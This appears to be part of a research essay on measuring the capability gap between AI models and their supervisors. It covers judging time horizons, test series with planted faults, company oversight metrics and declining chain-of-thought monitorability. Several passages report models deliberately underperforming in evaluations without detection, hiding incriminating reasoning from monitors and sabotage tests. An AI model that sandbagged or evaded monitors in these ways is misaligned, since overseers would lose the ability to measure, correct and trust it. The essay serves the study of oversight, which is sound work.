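Defenders of the gap view can reply that most of these failures are failures of judging ability. Since judging ability includes tools and time, a manager who sees only summaries or has a million transcripts to read is a poor judge of code. A model that shares another's blind spots is a poor judge of that particular model. The confirmation bias that misled human supervisors in earlier experiments would also count, so on this definition the gap was wide in every case.

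The reply fits how people usually talk about judging, but it makes the gap much less useful for prediction. Suppose a developer uses last year's model to supervise this year's and expects few problems because the two are nearly equal in capability. The supervisor then approves a serious error that it would have made itself. The developer can say the gap must have been wider than it seemed. But if the only sign of a wide gap is that oversight failed, the gap cannot explain the failure, and nobody could have used it to predict the failure.

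Under the narrower definition, a supervisor's general capability largely determines how well it judges, so a more capable supervisor should do better with the same evidence. Xu found no sign of this in nine models, though that is a small sample. Supervision can also get worse when the supervisor and the model it supervises are closer in capability, because they may make the same mistakes.

Developers could avoid the circularity by measuring judging ability in advance, for example with planted faults. This would give a real prediction, but only for that supervisor checking that model, with the same evidence and a similar amount of work, and only for the kinds of fault the developers had planted. Changing even one sentence of the supervisor's instructions could make the prediction out of date.

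Some of the failures fit the gap view better than others. More capable agents produce more work, so a supervisor with a fixed amount of time falls behind as they improve. Missing evidence fits much less well. When TV is 0, a supervisor can do no better than guess, whether the model it supervises is superhuman or barely competent. Even if we called this a wide gap, making the model less capable or the supervisor more capable would not narrow it.

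## How could the gap be tracked from one generation to the next?

To track the gap, developers would have to measure each new model's capability and its supervisors' judging ability the same way every time. Most of the methods already exist, but the harder part is choosing a scale that still works as models improve and keeping results comparable when the tests have to change.

### Choosing a scale

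"Twice as capable" has a literal meaning only on a scale with a true zero, such as compute or task length. Elo ratings have no true zero, so a model rated 1400 is not 1.4 times as capable as one rated 1000. Only the difference between the ratings matters, and it corresponds to the odds that one model beats the other.

Percentages work badly in a long series because scores bunch together near the limit, and a model that scores 60% can never double its score. For example, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The test can still be used to detect regressions in later models, but not further improvement.

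The same two models can look far apart on one scale and close together on another. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours on METR's software tasks, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The table shows how the gap would look on four scales if each model's odds of completing a task halved whenever the task's length doubled.

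| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 5 hours | 12 hours | A factor of 2.4 |
| Elo-style rating | *x* | *x* + 152 | 152 points |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 38% | 60% | 22 percentage points |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 95% | 98% | 3 percentage points |

Only the first row comes from METR's estimates. A developer who tested these models on 15-minute tasks would think they were almost equal.

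Even on a good scale, the estimate can be very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we treat the 5 hours for Opus 4.5 as exact, the newer model's horizon could be from 1.06 to 13 times as long. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and more often guessed how long those would take humans.

### A time horizon for judging

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure of how well models do tasks. A supervisor's *judging time horizon* would be the length of the longest task whose result it can grade correctly a set percentage of the time. Task length would still be the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not the time the supervisor needs to check it. The model and its supervisor would then be on the same scale, and the capability gap would be the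 ratio of their horizons.

The set rate has to be above 50%, the score a supervisor gets by guessing. A natural choice is 75% balanced accuracy, which is halfway between guessing and perfection, just as METR's 50% is halfway between failing every task and completing every task. If judging gets harder with length in the way that doing did in the last example, a supervisor with a judging horizon of *h* hours has a balanced accuracy on *t*-hour tasks of

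1/2 + 1/2 × *h*/(*h* + *t*).

For example, a manager with a two-hour judging horizon would score 90% on half-hour tasks, 75% on two-hour tasks, and 60% on eight-hour tasks. If the agent's time horizon is eight hours, the manager would do only slightly better than guessing on work at the agent's limit.

A stricter standard shortens the horizon a great deal. The same manager could reach a 98% success rate only on tasks of up to five minutes. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, gives an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one. The choice of standard affects the size of the gap but not the trend, as long as the curves keep their shape.

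Much of the material for a judging horizon already exists. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Engineers attempted each task about four times to establish its length, and a program scores the results. An experimenter could take AI agents' attempts at these tasks, hide the scores, and ask supervisors which attempts succeeded. Some of the uncertainty about task length would cancel out. METR estimates that averaging the engineers' times differently would make tasks about 25% longer, but this would lengthen both horizons and leave their ratio roughly the same.

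Nobody seems to have published a measured judging horizon. *The Verification Tax* (2026) uses the similar term "verification horizon" for a different limit, the model size beyond which a given amount of labelled data is too little to verify how often the model is wrong. In related work, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a test in which models scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also set a goal in its *Progress Report* (2025) of finding scaling laws for how well automated monitors work.

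One weakness of a judging horizon is that task length is a poor guide to how hard a result is to check, as formal proofs and hidden backdoors show. Experimenters would probably need separate horizons for different kinds of work. METR's tasks would cover only the kinds that are easier to check, because they all have automatic scorers.

The horizon also depends on whose work the supervisor is grading. A manager who can reliably grade four hours of a junior programmer's work may do much worse with an agent whose mistakes are more convincing. Experimenters would therefore have to measure the horizon again using each new model's work.

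### A test series for each new model

To track the gap, experimenters could start by collecting 400 finished pieces of work from each new model, half sound and half faulty, on tasks that take a skilled person between 15 minutes and several days. Some faults would be the model's own mistakes. The experimenters would tell the model to plant others, because a very capable model might make too few mistakes on short tasks to test the supervisors. The experimenters would know the right verdicts from hidden tests, experts' answers or the planted faults, and would keep them from the supervisors. For tasks beyond expert level, they would need a replacement for expert graders, such as computer-checked proofs.

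Three kinds of supervisor would then grade the same work.

- **Unaided people** get a fixed time for each item. They show what happens when the model improves and its supervisors do not.
- **People with AI help** get the same time. Half use the best current tools, and half use the tools from the first year of the series.
- **The previous generation's model** gets fixed instructions and a fixed computing budget.

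Experimenters would recruit new participants each time, because people who had taken part before might have learned from the experience. The new group might happen to be more skilled than the last, so every group would also grade the same set of work from an older model. If this year's group grades that work better than last year's did, the experimenters can allow for the difference when they compare the groups on newer models.

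Each measurement of the gap should record supervisors' time and confidence as well as their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. An interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Tracking only speed or supervisors' own opinions would have made this look like an improvement in judging.

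Measuring human supervisors precisely would be expensive. With 400 decisions and a score of about 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a change of less than about 6 points between generations could easily be chance. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 3,200 decisions per generation, or more than 1,000 hours of work at 20 minutes each. AI supervisors can make that many decisions much more cheaply, so their results would probably be more precise.

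The tasks would also have to change as models outgrow them. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, fixed or removed faulty tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Applying the correction only to new models would have made progress look slower than it was. Experimenters running a judging series should therefore keep all the work and verdicts so they can recalculate the whole series after any change.

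People will probably have to write most of the new tasks for now. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### Which results would show the gap widening?

Suppose the next model's time horizon is twice as long as today's. The table shows two possible results for its supervisors, with the last row calculated from the formula above.

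| | Today | The gap widens | Supervision keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's time horizon | 8 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Judging horizon of unaided people | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Judging horizon of people with current AI help | 4 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Judging horizon of the previous model | 4 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Gap for the best supervisors | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Best supervisors' accuracy at the model's limit | 67% | 62% | 67% |

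Unaided people fall behind in both cases, so their results alone could not show whether supervision was keeping up. In the last column, supervision keeps up entirely because of AI. Results from people using the original tools would show whether this came from better tools or more skilled people.

Supervisors' average accuracy across all tasks would be a bad summary. Most supervisors can still grade a 15-minute task when the model gets better at 16-hour ones, so the average might hardly change even if their accuracy on the longest tasks collapsed.

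If developers also train models on the supervisors' verdicts, they should publish the supervisor's score, the student's score and the strong ceiling beside performance gap recovered (PGR), since PGR can hold steady while the student falls further short of that ceiling. They should also plot PGR as two lines, one using the same training method for every generation and the other using the best method available at the time. Better methods alone can quadruple PGR on the same pair of models, so a single line mixing old and new methods would be almost impossible to interpret.

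*VeriHarness* (2026) avoids a similar confusion when testing a system for checking long pieces of AI work. In all its experiments, the model that produces the work also checks it. A stronger checker might have improved the results, but part of the gain would have come from the capability gap between the two models rather than from the system.

If the fixed-method line falls while the best-method line stays level, supervision is keeping up only because researchers keep finding better methods. Researchers also need to measure the best-method line on new tasks that they didn't use to choose the method. Anthropic considers designing such evaluations the main bottleneck for automated alignment research, because agents tend to overfit to any measure they are given.

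A model could also distort the series by hiding its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when the company pushed the model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. A model that did this unprompted would appear to have a shorter time horizon than it really had, and the gap would look narrower than it was.

### Measuring oversight inside AI companies

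Companies could also learn about the capability gap from their ordinary work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research has been automated and how this affects oversight. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets.

This gap can widen even if the model and its supervisors stay the same. For example, a company needs more oversight if it doubles the number of AI-written code changes, and managers reduce the oversight it gets if they skip reviews to meet a deadline. The capability gap mainly affects what Chan and colleagues call *oversight capacity*, the amount of oversight a company could achieve if it tried.

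The definition subtracts one quantity from another, but neither has a unit. Chan and colleagues look for signs that the need for oversight is rising or falling. They do not try to say how much is needed in total, because people will disagree about how to weigh safety against cost and speed. Five of their metrics seem most relevant to the capability gap.

| What the company would measure | Feasibility |
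|---|---|
| Share of AI-generated work with defects, at each level of review | Low to moderate |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that its oversight systems catch in a controlled test | Low to moderate |
| Number and severity of AI systems' real attempts to subvert research | Low to moderate |
| Performance of people, AI, and people with AI on the same research tasks | Moderate |
| How researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI work | Moderate |

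They advise companies to start tracking oversight with researchers' time, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. These measures would show how much oversight takes place but little about its quality, since an hour of review counts the same whether or not the reviewer understood the code.

Chan and colleagues think the defect rate tracks the oversight gap directly. A company would take a random sample of its AI-generated code changes and data analyses, and record who reviewed each one and how much AI helped. It would later record any defects, how severe they were, and when they were found.

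A recorded defect rate includes only the defects that someone finds. Suppose 10% of this year's code changes have a serious defect and later checks find 60% of them, so the company records a rate of 6%. Next year, 12% of changes have a serious defect, but the defects are subtler and the checks find only 40% of them. The recorded rate falls to 4.8% even though the true rate has risen. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

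The sabotage test avoids this problem because the experimenters know what the model was told to do. It is the metric most like the test series, and a company could repeat it for every new model. Because the model is told to misbehave, the test measures whether oversight would catch it, but not how often a model would misbehave unprompted.

Companies may not want to publish these results, because a high defect rate would be embarrassing and details of missed sabotage could help an attacker. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some metrics only with outside auditors or governments. The public would then have to trust a lot that it couldn't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

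### Training models to supervise

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, wants to improve judging ability directly by training models that specialise in oversight. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) set out the plan in July. The oversight model would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the model it will supervise. It would then practise harder oversight tasks whose answers can be verified, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether a model has an objective it would not admit to.

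Each experiment is a short program that changes something about the supervised model, such as its prompt or internal activity, and measures the effect. To look for deliberate underperformance, for example, a program generates 20 tasks and gives them to the model with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation. Another AI model rates the skill of the answers out of 10, and the program reports whether the label lowered the average by more than 1.5 points. The oversight model learns to predict some of a program's results from the others, which might include predicting which kinds of task would produce such a drop.

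The main attraction is that running the program gives the right answer, so no person has to grade anything. Steinhardt concludes that the training data can never be wrong. That holds for the program's output, but the output may not measure what people want to know. For example, a model that suspected it was being tested even without the label might underperform in both conditions and show no drop. Under the plan, a person can examine the code and data behind each answer. This still requires judgment, but it is probably much easier than reading everything the model does.

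An oversight model of this kind would be a useful addition to the test series. Experimenters could test it on a new model straight away and again after training it on experiments with that model. The difference between the two results would show how quickly its skill goes out of date. The oversight model would be most useful for questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is hiding its ability, and less useful for checking whether the billing software rounds invoices correctly.

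Steinhardt plans to scale up in stages, roughly like the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to check at each stage whether the approach is working. Transluce later published *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation* in August and *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* in November. If oversight skill grows predictably with computing power, developers could estimate how much computing power supervision needs to keep up with their next model.

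### What has been published about successive models

In 2025, a group of AI researchers asked developers to report how *monitorable* their models are. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the group included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Monitors often read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts.

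OpenAI compared two generations when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety overview reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for ordinary conditions and for tests in which the model tries to evade its monitors. According to The Stack, Micah Carroll of OpenAI called the model "a very significant jump in capabilities, but also an important decrease in monitorability".

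If the gap were widening, we would expect models to become more capable and monitoring to become less effective. But monitorability can also fall because a model writes down less of its reasoning, which a more capable monitor could not fix. The overview also gives the direction of the change but no figure that readers could compare with the next model's.

Lower monitorability makes some of OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older Sol. If the monitors caught 80% of Sol's incidents but only 50% of Astra's, a drop in incidents of just a fifth, from 100 to 80, would halve the flags, from 80 to 40. The real effect of lower monitorability may be much smaller, because OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring.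 Even so, a count of flags is little use as a measure of misbehaviour without an estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss.

OpenAI's researchers expect chain-of-thought monitorability to keep declining as models become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

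AISI may be better placed than any one developer to produce a series of measurements across generations, because it has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, it published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how oversight was likely to erode, which drew on 25 interviews with experts. It has since used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

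A series run by outside testers also depends on developers giving them the same access every time. According to Astra's system card, which The Stack quotes, in AISI's tests up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. If the next model came with complete summaries, it might look easier to monitor even if it behaved the same way.
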